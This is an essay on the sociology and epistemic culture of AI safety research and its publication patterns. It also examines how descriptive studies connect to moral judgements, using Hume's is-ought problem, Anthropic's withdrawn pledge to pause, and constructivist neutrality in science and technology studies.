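Many people who work on AI safety at AI companies also belong to a wider community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how members developed and maintained this community. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas came partly from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

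Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas of the community's activity: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they described an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still following research on the community's forums. They wrote that this resembles a real career path. They also described the role of money, particularly grants made in 2022 by a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before the exchange went bankrupt.

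*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, and proposes a code of research norms partly in response to it. According to the paper, Ahmed and colleagues found close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would come to think alike. They also found that a fairly small group had great influence on policy.

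The team inferred from these observations that several overlapping communities had become one, and that its members' positions in companies, universities and policy organisations would keep it influential. The forums and competitions are good evidence of how members recruit and persuade one another, but weaker evidence of how a developer makes decisions, because an employee who reads a safety forum may have no say over a release date.

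Ahmed and colleagues recommended few specific reforms and set no minimum standard for good safety research. They argued that anyone who wants to evaluate the community's claims needs to understand the culture in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge have grown together, and they called for further research.

Some evidence from within the field suggests less unity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how people could prevent one. It found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might suppose. However, the interviewer had asked the experts to give their own views rather than defer to others, which may have brought out more disagreement than they would show when they have to act together.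 Ahmed and colleagues chose to study places where the community meets, which may have made the community look more united than it was.

The two descriptions could both be correct, because people who share values, methods and sources of funding can still disagree about what will happen. But working in AI safety does not mean that a researcher holds a particular moral view. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gave the belief that safety practitioners are all committed longtermists as an example of an oversimplified story.

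Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, largely out of their study. Scholars in many fields know one another, use jargon and rely on reputation, so without a comparison the study can describe these habits in AI safety but can't show that they are stronger there than elsewhere. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the writer acknowledged that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

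Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum that many members of the community use. The only criticism in the short discussion was that the introduction was hard to read and had no obvious main point, and no one disputed the study's findings.

The field the study describes has since grown very quickly. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers at ten large conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. Many of the newcomers may have come through ordinary computer science courses and have little to do with the forums or effective altruism. Anyone using the 2024 study to explain a decision made in 2026 should first check whether its description still applies to the people involved.

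### What safety researchers publish

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro released the most detailed of these counts. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from the ten conferences, covering 2020 to 2025, by title and abstract. After a second round of checks, also by a language model, they counted 4,226 papers as AI ethics and 2,182 as AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

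The two groups of researchers used very different evidence. A paper could fall into more than one of the following categories.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
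| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 of the 2,182 safety papers studied people, compared with about 440 of the ethics papers. These counts include studies of any participants, such as chatbot users, so the number of papers that studied AI developers is probably much smaller. About one in nine safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with more than three quarters of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

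The conferences also accepted few papers on the catastrophic risks the safety field is known for. Silva and Oduro found 28 on biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by models, and methods for controlling untrusted models. Almost three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting what happens inside a model, attacking it to find weaknesses, or training it to behave as intended.

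### How much depends on the definition of safety

The count covers only the main programmes of the ten conferences. It omits journals and workshops, as well as preprints and company reports, where safety researchers often publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh dealt with this in their own analysis by adding papers from the websites of 35 research groups and individual authors. Developers also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports, so the figure of 28 papers is a poor measure of how much testing companies do. A conference paper that described interviews in its main text but not in its abstract would also not have been counted as a study of people.

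The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, centred on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, because it resembles the one in company frameworks. They normally classified a paper about racial bias in a language model as ethics. They acknowledged that this made it partly true by definition that ethics researchers were the ones who studied race.

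In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defended a broader definition of AI safety, which they called the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. Most of the ethics papers would then count as safety papers. If all of them did, about 7% of the combined group would study people. That share is still small, but there would no longer be a contrast between a safety field that ignores people and an ethics field that studies them.

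Silva and Oduro anticipated part of this objection. They checked how each abstract described racial harm, regardless of the paper's class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the language of safety. Several of the others had found that safety measures caused racial harm. For instance, filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers presented this as an ethics problem. Unlike the figure of 1.1%, the finding about vocabulary doesn't depend on how the study sorted the papers.

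The classifications weren't perfectly reliable. A different language model repeated the second round on a sample and agreed with 85% of the original decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper. Because most papers passed this test, many of the agreements could have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. Agreement was better on whether an abstract mentioned social harm (kappa 0.70). One of the researchers then examined 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 96. Errors of this size could change the totals somewhat but are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the two fields.

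Silva and Oduro explained the pattern with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. By this account, the field regards a harm as a catastrophe only if it would reach people like him. They had said in advance which results would count against their expectations, and they didn't find those results. But a simpler explanation, division of labour, would produce similar numbers. Researchers may send papers on race to ethics conferences because they expect knowledgeable reviewers there, and someone trained in machine learning may run automated tests because they are cheap and familiar. Abstracts rarely record why a researcher chose a topic, so the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

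They called on researchers and policymakers to resist the trend and build an evaluation system accountable to Black communities. Because that demand also rests on a moral view, a reader could accept every number in the study and still reject it. A reader who already held that view might need far less data to be persuaded.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a similar difficulty inferring researchers' intentions from their papers. They studied 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and asked how each dealt with the tension between the two fields. A language model scored the papers on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined its ideas with their own. On these scores, 95.4% of the papers counted as "disengagement". Only 59 explored the disagreements and looked for common ground, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

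Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss these tensions. But a paper on how a model stores facts could score low simply because its writers had no reason to mention AI ethics. The 95.4% figure shows how seldom researchers discuss the other field in print, but it is weak evidence of how many refuse to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended cooperation on shared problems, such as transparency and weak governance. They said that studying the institutions and incentives behind the division would require fieldwork, which they hadn't done.

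### Why so few studies of people?

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, of whom 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI and society together, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical or philosophical questions. People in all four groups broadly agreed that research with human participants produces useful evidence, but technical researchers valued it less than the others did. They also collaborated less across disciplines.

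Respondents said their most important obstacles were a lack of time, money and participants. Many also described pressure from supervisors, institutions or their sector. These answers make it harder to believe that safety researchers avoid studying people only because they don't care about them. But respondents may have chosen answers that make them look good, since a lack of money is more comfortable to admit than a lack of interest.

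Bo and colleagues inferred that differences in training and in ideas about good evidence divide the field. The survey fits this interpretation but can't show whether technical training teaches people to distrust interviews or people who already distrust them choose technical work. Some technical researchers may also study problems that interviews with users would do little to solve, such as how a model performs multiplication.

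About 71% of the survey respondents worked in universities, and ten of the 17 interviewees had conducted research with people or had related experience. A random sample of engineers at AI companies might have been less enthusiastic about such research. Bo and colleagues recommended that the field work out which questions need human participants and make these studies easier to run. They also warned against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants for appearance's sake.

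Explainable AI has been used as an example of what can go wrong without testing with users. Researchers in this field build tools that show why a model gave a particular answer, and many assumed that these explanations would help people work with the system. When others tested this assumption with users, they found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. A safety practice that has passed every automated test could also fail in use. For example, users might learn to ignore a warning.

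## What must be added to a description before a judgement follows

David Hume raised the problem in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Hume thought this change mattered greatly because "ought" expresses a new relation. He thought the writers should justify the change, because he found it "altogether inconceivable" that this relation could be deduced from others so different from it.

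Scholars still dispute what Hume meant. Many later philosophers drew from the passage the logical rule that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. If the rule holds, then on the strong reading no description, however detailed, can ground a normative judgement. Someone who spent ten years observing Anthropic's managers still could not deduce from the observations alone that dropping the pledge to pause was wrong.

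### Attempts to derive an "ought"

In *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960), the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior attacked the rule with a deliberately silly argument:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Prior then asked whether its conclusion is an ethical statement, and the rule fails either way. If it is, he has derived an ethical statement from a factual one. If it isn't, anyone can combine it with another non-ethical premise, the false claim that tea-drinking is not common in England, and validly conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

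Another of Prior's examples is closer to how people use descriptions. If undertakers are church officers, then undertakers ought to do whatever all church officers ought to do. By the same reasoning, since Anthropic is a frontier developer, it ought to do whatever all frontier developers ought to do. This conclusion contains an "ought", but it would be true even if frontier developers had no duties.

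Greg Restall and Gillian Russell answered Prior in *Barriers to Implication* (2010) by stating the rule more carefully. In effect, they hold the facts fixed and vary what people ought to do. A sentence is descriptive if varying this never changes whether the sentence is true. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some such change would make it false. Prior's sentence about tea and New Zealanders is neither. It is true whatever people ought to do if tea-drinking is common, but its truth depends on what they ought to do if tea-drinking is rare.

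With these definitions, a consistent set of descriptive sentences never entails a normative one. In any situation where all the premises are true, the conclusion is either already false or can be made false by changing the norms. Changing the norms leaves the premises true, because they are descriptive. Either way, the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

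Prior's examples don't refute this restricted rule, since each relies on a mixed sentence. But the proof assumes that norms can vary while the facts stay the same. A philosopher who thinks that certain facts necessarily bring duties with them will reject that assumption.

John Searle argued that a promise is a fact of this sort. His *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) starts from what a man named Jones says:

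1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added conditions to connect the steps. For example, Jones must have understood the words and not been acting in a play, and Smith must not have released him. Searle held that each condition was either factual or true by definition. In his view, promises resemble "outs" in baseball, which exist only because people follow certain rules, and the rules of promising include the obligation to keep them.

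R. M. Hare made what became the standard objection to Searle's argument in *The Promising Game* (1964). An anthropologist can report that the members of a society treat certain words as binding without thinking that anyone is really bound. To conclude from Jones's words that Jones ought to do something, the speaker must accept the rule that such words bind people, and Hare thought accepting it was already a moral commitment. Searle answered that people who use "promise" in its ordinary sense have accepted the rule. But Hare's anthropologist can still use the word merely to report what others believe.

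Hare seems to be right that the derivation contains a bridge premise. But few readers would dispute that premise, since nearly everyone who reads about Anthropic's pledge makes promises and expects others to keep theirs. They are more likely to dispute whether Anthropic met Searle's conditions. Jones said "I hereby promise" to a named person, whereas the original policy addressed nobody in particular and, in the words PC Gamer quoted, "implicitly" required a pause.

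### The pledge to pause as three arguments

To see more easily what a judgement requires beyond a description, suppose a researcher has established that competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In reality, the company blamed ambiguous tests and the political climate as well as competition, and Mowshowitz thought a newspaper's explanation by competitive pressure was not wrong but left a lot out.

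The first bridge premise concerns expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

1. Competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.
2. Dropping the pledge caused more expected harm than keeping it would have.
3. **Bridge premise:** A company acts wrongly if it drops a safety practice and thereby increases expected harm.
4. Therefore, Anthropic acted wrongly.

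This argument does not depend directly on why Anthropic dropped the pledge, so the conclusion would follow even if the reason had nothing to do with competition. Competition still matters as evidence for the second line, because the harm from keeping the pledge depends on what rivals would have done.

Some invented figures show how much the verdict can depend on what rivals are expected to do. Suppose keeping the pledge leads to a pause. If rivals race ahead during the pause, the chance of a catastrophe is 4%, and if they slow down too, it is 1%. If Anthropic drops the pledge, the chance is 3% in either case. Let *r* be the probability that rivals race ahead. Keeping the pledge gives a risk of 4*r* + 1(1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*, per cent, which is lower than 3% only if *r* is less than two thirds. Two people who agree on every other figure will reach opposite verdicts if one puts *r* at a half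 and the other at four fifths.

Public evidence about *r* is thin. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, but their companies stand to lose from slowing down. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments. The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

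GovAI had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs. If they did, Anthropic's decision caused harm beyond its own models. But the companies may all have been responding to the same pressure, in which case their weaker policies support Anthropic's prediction that rivals would not have waited.

The pledge could also have reduced harm without ever leading to a pause. Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The new policy relies on a published roadmap of safety goals to create similar pressure. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. A researcher could compare how often staff delayed a launch to put a safeguard in place under each policy.

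Someone could also reject this measure of harm. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to argue from "marginal risk", meaning that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. A critic who thinks that every developer must keep the risk from its own models low, whatever others do, is using a different bridge premise, one to which the value of *r* is irrelevant.

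A second bridge premise concerns public promises.

1. Competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.
2. The pledge was a public promise, and the people to whom Anthropic made it had not released the company.
3. **Bridge premise:** A company acts wrongly if it withdraws a public safety promise because competition has made the promise costly to keep.
4. Therefore, Anthropic acted wrongly.

This argument depends on why Anthropic withdrew the pledge. If Anthropic had withdrawn it after discovering that pausing was itself dangerous, and for that reason, the bridge premise would not apply. The reason would be irrelevant under a stricter premise that a company must never withdraw such a promise.

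To defend the second line, a researcher must establish what Anthropic promised and to whom. The company has pointed out that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and the first version included a commitment to update it regularly. But GovAI's researchers wrote that many people had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression".

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to weigh this second kind of evidence. Scanlon argued that the duty to keep a promise comes from deliberately giving someone an assurance they want. On that view, what employees told outsiders could create an obligation even if the policy's text left a way out.

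Impossibility would be a weak excuse here, because the old policy required a company without the required safeguards to pause, and pausing remained possible. This holds even though Anthropic may be right that one company can't build the most demanding safeguards alone. The timing does help Anthropic, because it withdrew the pledge before a pause was due. People who cancel a promise in advance may still wrong those who relied on it, but at least they give them time to make other plans.

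A third bridge premise concerns the consent of the people at risk.

1. Competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.
2. By doing so, Anthropic exposed people to a serious risk without their agreement or that of anyone entitled to agree for them.
3. **Bridge premise:** A company acts wrongly if it exposes people to a serious risk without such agreement.
4. Therefore, Anthropic acted wrongly.

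The relevant facts are who faces the risk and who had a say. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The public may learn of a change only on the day it takes effect. Outside reviewers of the company's risk reports can publish objections but have no veto.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argued in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't settle whether an AI system is safe, because the people it affects may value different things and no agreed standard may exist yet. They concluded that developers should create channels through which these people can object and help change what the system is for. They counted everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder.

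Because "safe" is vague, somebody has to decide what it means, but the vagueness doesn't determine who. An expert regulator could also set a standard. Dobbe and colleagues based their conclusion partly on an explicit democratic premise, that making technology safe for everyone affected requires continuing collective participation.

A strict demand for consent would also forbid too much. Drivers expose pedestrians to risk without asking each of them, and a pause could delay medicines for patients who never agreed to wait. Most defenders of the premise would therefore accept consent through a legislature or a similar body. Even then, the argument counts against more than the February decision, because Anthropic had also decided for itself which risks were "acceptable" under the old policy, and its rivals make such decisions too.

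Three people could thus accept the same study and still disagree about the decision. One who considers only expected harm and thinks rivals would have raced ahead will find it acceptable. Another, who thinks Anthropic made a binding promise, will call it wrong. A third, who insists on consent, will say it replaced one unauthorised policy with another.

Many people hold all three premises, as W. D. Ross did in a general way. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he treated keeping promises and avoiding harm as separate duties, either of which can outweigh the other in a particular case. People who hold all three premises must therefore also judge which duty is weightier in this case. GovAI's verdict rested on another premise, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. This implies that withdrawing a pledge openly is better than keeping it insincerely.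 Keeping the pledge and pausing might have been better still, but GovAI thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so.

### Premises that published studies leave unstated

Published studies rarely spell out their premises. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but left it vague who would have to answer for actual harm. They concluded that researchers in human-computer interaction must challenge how companies present safety.

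A reader could accept the finding and still ask why anyone must act on it. The argument needs a premise such as "those who build and profit from a powerful technology should be answerable for the harm it does, and scholars should oppose language that obscures this". De and colleagues' definition of safety already includes part of this premise. They defined safety as more than the absence of harm, as "the intertwining of inclusion, equitable access, transparency, and accountability". By that definition, a company that is vague about accountability falls short on safety even if its models never hurt anyone. Someone who uses "safety" to mean a low risk of catastrophe could agree with every observation about the documents and see no failing in them.

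Their description is also open to other readings. Anthropic asked for regulation that is "as surgical as possible", which De and colleagues read as resistance to regulatory constraints. The company's stated reason was that burdensome rules would discredit the ones needed to prevent catastrophe. Google advised governments not to change liability law until research had shown that existing contract and tort law had failed. A critic may find this advice self-serving, but it suggests Google thought injured people should rely on contract and tort law.

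The companies may already accept part of the missing premise. Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpreted this as presenting such uses as exceptions, which strengthens Google's authority over everything else. But someone making an argument about consent could cite the same sentence as a concession.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, moved from description to recommendation in a similar way. They studied what STS scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of the future that a society might reach through science and technology. They chose one text for each of three groups:

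- For people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, they read *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- For "accelerationists", who want faster development, they read *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.
- For critics of AI's present harms, they read the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

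Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how three texts depict the future, society, science and people's ability to change course. MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments can halt development. Andreessen expects abundance if regulators stay out of the way. DAIR wants affected communities to share control of research and to be free to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as predicting that AI will otherwise entrench existing inequalities. They concluded that all three texts are deterministic and narrow the range of policies people consider, and that governments should instead try policies on a small scale, watch the results and revise them with broad public participation.

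Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each text presents the future of AI as fixed unless society adopts the remedy it recommends.
2. Such stories narrow the options that policymakers consider.
3. **Unstated premise:** Policymakers ought to keep many options open and choose among them by their observed results.
4. Therefore, policymakers should reject these stories and govern by experiment.

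The second line is a causal claim, and three manifestos are weak evidence for it. Oldenburg and Papyshev found similar assumptions in the policies of several governments, but acknowledged that they hadn't studied how the ideas reached policymakers. "Deterministic" is also a strong word for a warning that people can still act on.

The larger difficulty is that a narrow range of options may be the right one. If MIRI is correct that the first misaligned superintelligence would end human control, nobody could revise the policy after seeing the result. Showing that a text leaves little choice does not show that its prediction is false. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledged that nuclear regulators learned from past accidents, whereas an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt. They answered that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but left open whether the comparison with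 nuclear power holds.

They also answered the charge that their approach lacks a moral foundation. A policy that judges only by results might tolerate a discriminatory system because it is efficient. They replied that principles would emerge from open, inclusive and well-informed deliberation, citing the European Union's data protection law as an example. Yet they described that law as explicitly grounded in dignity, autonomy and human rights. Their insistence that deliberation include everyone is also a moral standard, and they did not derive it from observing AI's effects.

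### Words that describe and judge at once

Bridge premises may be unnecessary when a description already contains evaluative words. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "brave" and "negligent" thick concepts because they seem to describe and evaluate together. "Wrong" and "good" are thin by comparison, since they convey little about what happened. If a researcher can truthfully report that a company was reckless, a further premise condemning the company might seem redundant.

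Hilary Putnam argued along these lines in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), drawing in part on Dewey's rejection of a sharp division between facts and values. A parent who calls a child's teacher cruel has already criticised the teacher. But a historian can also use the word in an ordinary causal explanation, by writing that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions. Putnam denied that anyone could replace "cruel" with a neutral word that picks out the same acts. "Causing deep suffering" also covers surgery before anaesthetics, which wasn't cruel. On his view, people can apply the word correctly to new cases only if they understand its evaluative point.

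Other philosophers, including Hare, separate such words into a description and an evaluation. They can point out that people sometimes agree on the description but refuse to use the word. Andreessen's manifesto, for example, associates critics of technology with "Luddites". Someone may want slower development and still reject the label because it implies that this wish is foolish. Pekka Väyrynen went further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that speakers normally convey the evaluation by using such words, but that it is not part of what the words mean.

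The legal terms "reckless" and "negligent" combine description with evaluation. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code defines a reckless person as one who consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Interviews and emails could show that managers knew of a risk and ignored it, but judging the risk unjustifiable also requires a standard of justification. Calling Anthropic reckless therefore already relies on a bridge premise about what makes a risk justifiable.

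Negligence has a famous formula. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent who fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 billion and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. *P* × *L* is then $5 billion, so by this test it is negligent not to pause. The figures are imaginary, but in a real case research could help to estimate them. The inequality itself is a moral and legal standard, and so is the decision to express deaths in dollars.

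Putnam may still be right that nobody could learn to use "reckless" from a list of neutral facts. People can judge a safety practice without settling the dispute over the word's meaning. Whichever side is right, a reader who thinks the risk was justified will deny that the company was reckless, and a researcher who used the word must then defend the standard they applied.

Companies also choose words that express approval as well as describe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to developers that would pause to put safeguards in place as "responsible developers". A researcher who repeats that phrase without quotation marks is also praising those developers.

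### When people accept a practice

Asking people what they think of a technology is also not enough to establish that it is ethically acceptable. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017), which uses nuclear energy as a main example, Behnam Taebi argues that ethical acceptability depends on the moral questions a technology raises, such as who receives the benefits and who bears the risks.

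A town might agree to store nuclear waste because it needs the money. A survey would record acceptance, but the waste will remain dangerous to people who aren't yet born and so can't answer. Residents can also reject a fairly safe project because they were given false information about it.

Taebi thought surveys could still be useful to ethics. He recommended wide reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls and Norman Daniels developed, in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, their moral principles and their background theories until these fit together. Studies of public opinion can add judgements and concerns that experts have missed. A widely held opinion can still be rejected, for instance when it conflicts with a principle that the same people will not give up.

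If most of Anthropic's customers stayed after February 2026, that would show that people who benefit from the models accept the policy, but it would be poor evidence that the policy is acceptable to everyone a catastrophe could affect. Acceptance matters more under the consent premise, because agreement is then one of the facts in question. The researcher would have to find out whether the people at risk knew about the change, understood it and were free to refuse.

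Bioethicists have had a similar dispute since many of them began using interviews and surveys. Critics accused this "empirical ethics" of deriving "ought" from "is", of defining moral goodness as some natural property, and of ignoring the distinction between facts and values. Rob de Vries and Bert Gordijn argued in *Empirical Ethics and Its Alleged Meta-Ethical Fallacies* (2009) that empirical research in ethics need not commit any of these three errors.

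Suppose a survey finds that most doctors withhold a fatal diagnosis from some patients. Concluding from this that the practice is permissible would mistake acceptance for acceptability. Suppose another survey finds that nearly all these patients want to know. Together with the premise that doctors should respect such wishes, this finding counts against the practice. Both arguments use survey data, but the second also includes an explicit moral premise that others can question.

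### What a description supplies

Once someone has stated a bridge premise, much of the remaining work is empirical. The researcher has to establish how rivals would have responded, what employees promised, or whether anybody consulted the people at risk. These facts can be harder to settle than the moral question. Most people agree that companies should not increase the risk of catastrophe for profit, but they often disagree about whether a particular decision did so.

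Descriptions can also reveal what else a company could have done, which matters because saying that it ought to have acted differently usually implies that it could have. GovAI, for example, suggested smaller commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, instead of either pausing alone or dropping its pledge. The company could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. A researcher with access to the company could ask whether anyone had proposed these measures and why the leadership left them out. Competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out if rivals would have gained little from them.

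A good account also identifies who bears the risk. De and colleagues found that the companies' policies transfer part of the work of safety to users, who must follow rules on prohibited uses and report problems. Total harm could decrease while more of what remains falls on people with little time or knowledge to protect themselves. Assessing this shift calls for a bridge premise about fairness rather than one about expected harm.

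Finally, researchers can investigate whether a practice serves its stated aim. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that some evaluations follow from facts because the thing being evaluated has a function. A watch that keeps terrible time is a bad watch, and by similar reasoning, a capability threshold that never gives warning in time is a bad threshold. Anthropic wanted its thresholds to create wider agreement about the risks, and by its own account this mostly did not happen.

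The company can't dismiss that criticism as someone else's moral opinion, since the aim was its own. But a practice can serve a bad aim perfectly. A release process that exists to protect a company from lawsuits may do that and still leave the public in danger.

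## Why constructivists declined to judge, and what their critics said

A researcher who has described a safety practice could state a bridge premise and then judge the practice. Many constructivists chose not to. They first adopted this restraint as a rule for explaining scientific beliefs, then applied it to machines. Critics accused them of extending it to right and wrong as well.

### The symmetry rule

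The philosopher and sociologist David Bloor set out the symmetry rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He wanted sociologists to look for the causes of true scientific beliefs as well as false ones, and to explain both with the same kinds of cause. If ambition, training or loyalty to colleagues could explain why some physicists believed in a particle that doesn't exist, a sociologist should also ask what part these played in the belief in particles that do exist. Bloor expected sociologists to let their own theories be explained in the same way.

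The rule was aimed at an older approach that Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, called a "sociology of scientific error". Social scientists had accepted the view of the most authoritative scientists and then explained why anyone disagreed. Martin read dozens of studies of the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to reduce tooth decay, and almost all of them assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct. They examined whether opponents were poorly educated, old, conservative, alienated or confused, but seemed to treat supporters' beliefs as needing no explanation. They hardly mentioned the scientific evidence that critics had raised.

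Scientists in an ongoing dispute don't yet know who is right, so a claim's being true isn't enough to persuade them. They also need something like a measurement they trust or a colleague's report. A researcher who decides in advance that one side was right is likely to treat its victory as natural and stop asking how it won, and so may never find out whether the winners had better instruments or more friends among journal editors.

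Anyone studying an AI developer can make the same mistake. A few days before Anthropic declared its own research threshold met, METR suspected that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A researcher who concludes that METR was right will ask why Anthropic was slow, and may suspect commercial motives. Under the symmetry rule, the researcher must also ask how METR reached its view, including what information it had and what its evaluators stood to gain from finding a problem. A researcher who started by assuming that one side was right could easily overlook that Anthropic's declaration relied partly on expectations about future models, and so didn't simply prove METR right.

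A symmetrical account can still find that one side reasoned better, for example by running careful tests while the other relied on a hunch. Even so, *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* argues that symmetry, though crucial to the sociology of science, also led sociologists to ignore certain types of research.

### From beliefs to machines

The rule barred sociologists from using a theory's truth to explain why scientists accepted it. Pinch and Bijker extended it to technology, so sociologists also couldn't use the fact that a machine works to explain why people adopted it. Aibar (1996) explained in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that constructivists treat "working" as an outcome of the process they study, so it can't also be the original cause.

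A researcher who follows this rule would explain why AI developers adopted capability thresholds by asking who found thresholds convincing and what else those people wanted from them. The researcher wouldn't write that developers adopted thresholds because they prevent disasters, since nobody could have known that in 2023. This is a sensible way to explain the adoption, because an effect that people discover later can't have caused their earlier decision, but it is no reason to ignore the effects altogether. Many constructivists nevertheless practised a broader restraint, methodological agnosticism, which set aside both a technology's effects and the question of whether it was any good.

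Keulartz, Schermer and colleagues (2004), in *Ethics in Technological Culture*, wrote that the most influential approaches in STS had a "normative deficit" and an "agnostic or even antagonistic attitude toward ethics". They proposed a pragmatist remedy. They still thought ethicists had much to learn from STS, and used contraception as an example. A woman on the pill has to remember to take it. Norplant, six hormone-releasing rods that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm, works for up to five years, so part of the responsibility moves to the doctor and the device. An ethicist who thinks of both products only as birth control will miss this. But the description doesn't settle whether the woman should welcome the change as a relief or resent it as a loss of control.

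Neutrality can be a rule for doing research or the larger claim that no judgement is better than any other. Researchers who adopt the rule set aside the question of who was right while they explain a dispute. Scott, Richards and Martin pointed out that such researchers may or may not believe in an underlying scientific truth. A historian can explain why a seventeenth-century court convicted a woman of witchcraft, citing the judges' beliefs and the village's quarrels, and still think an acquittal would have been better. Someone who accepted the larger claim couldn't say that the court was wrong or that researchers ought to be neutral.

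The rule still has defenders outside STS. Max Weber proposed in the early twentieth century that social scientists should aim at value neutrality, although he accepted that their values would guide what they studied. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, acknowledged that most researchers now reject this proposal, but argued that this is mostly because they misunderstand it. He also thought that advocates of a "normative sociology" rarely address its fundamental problems.

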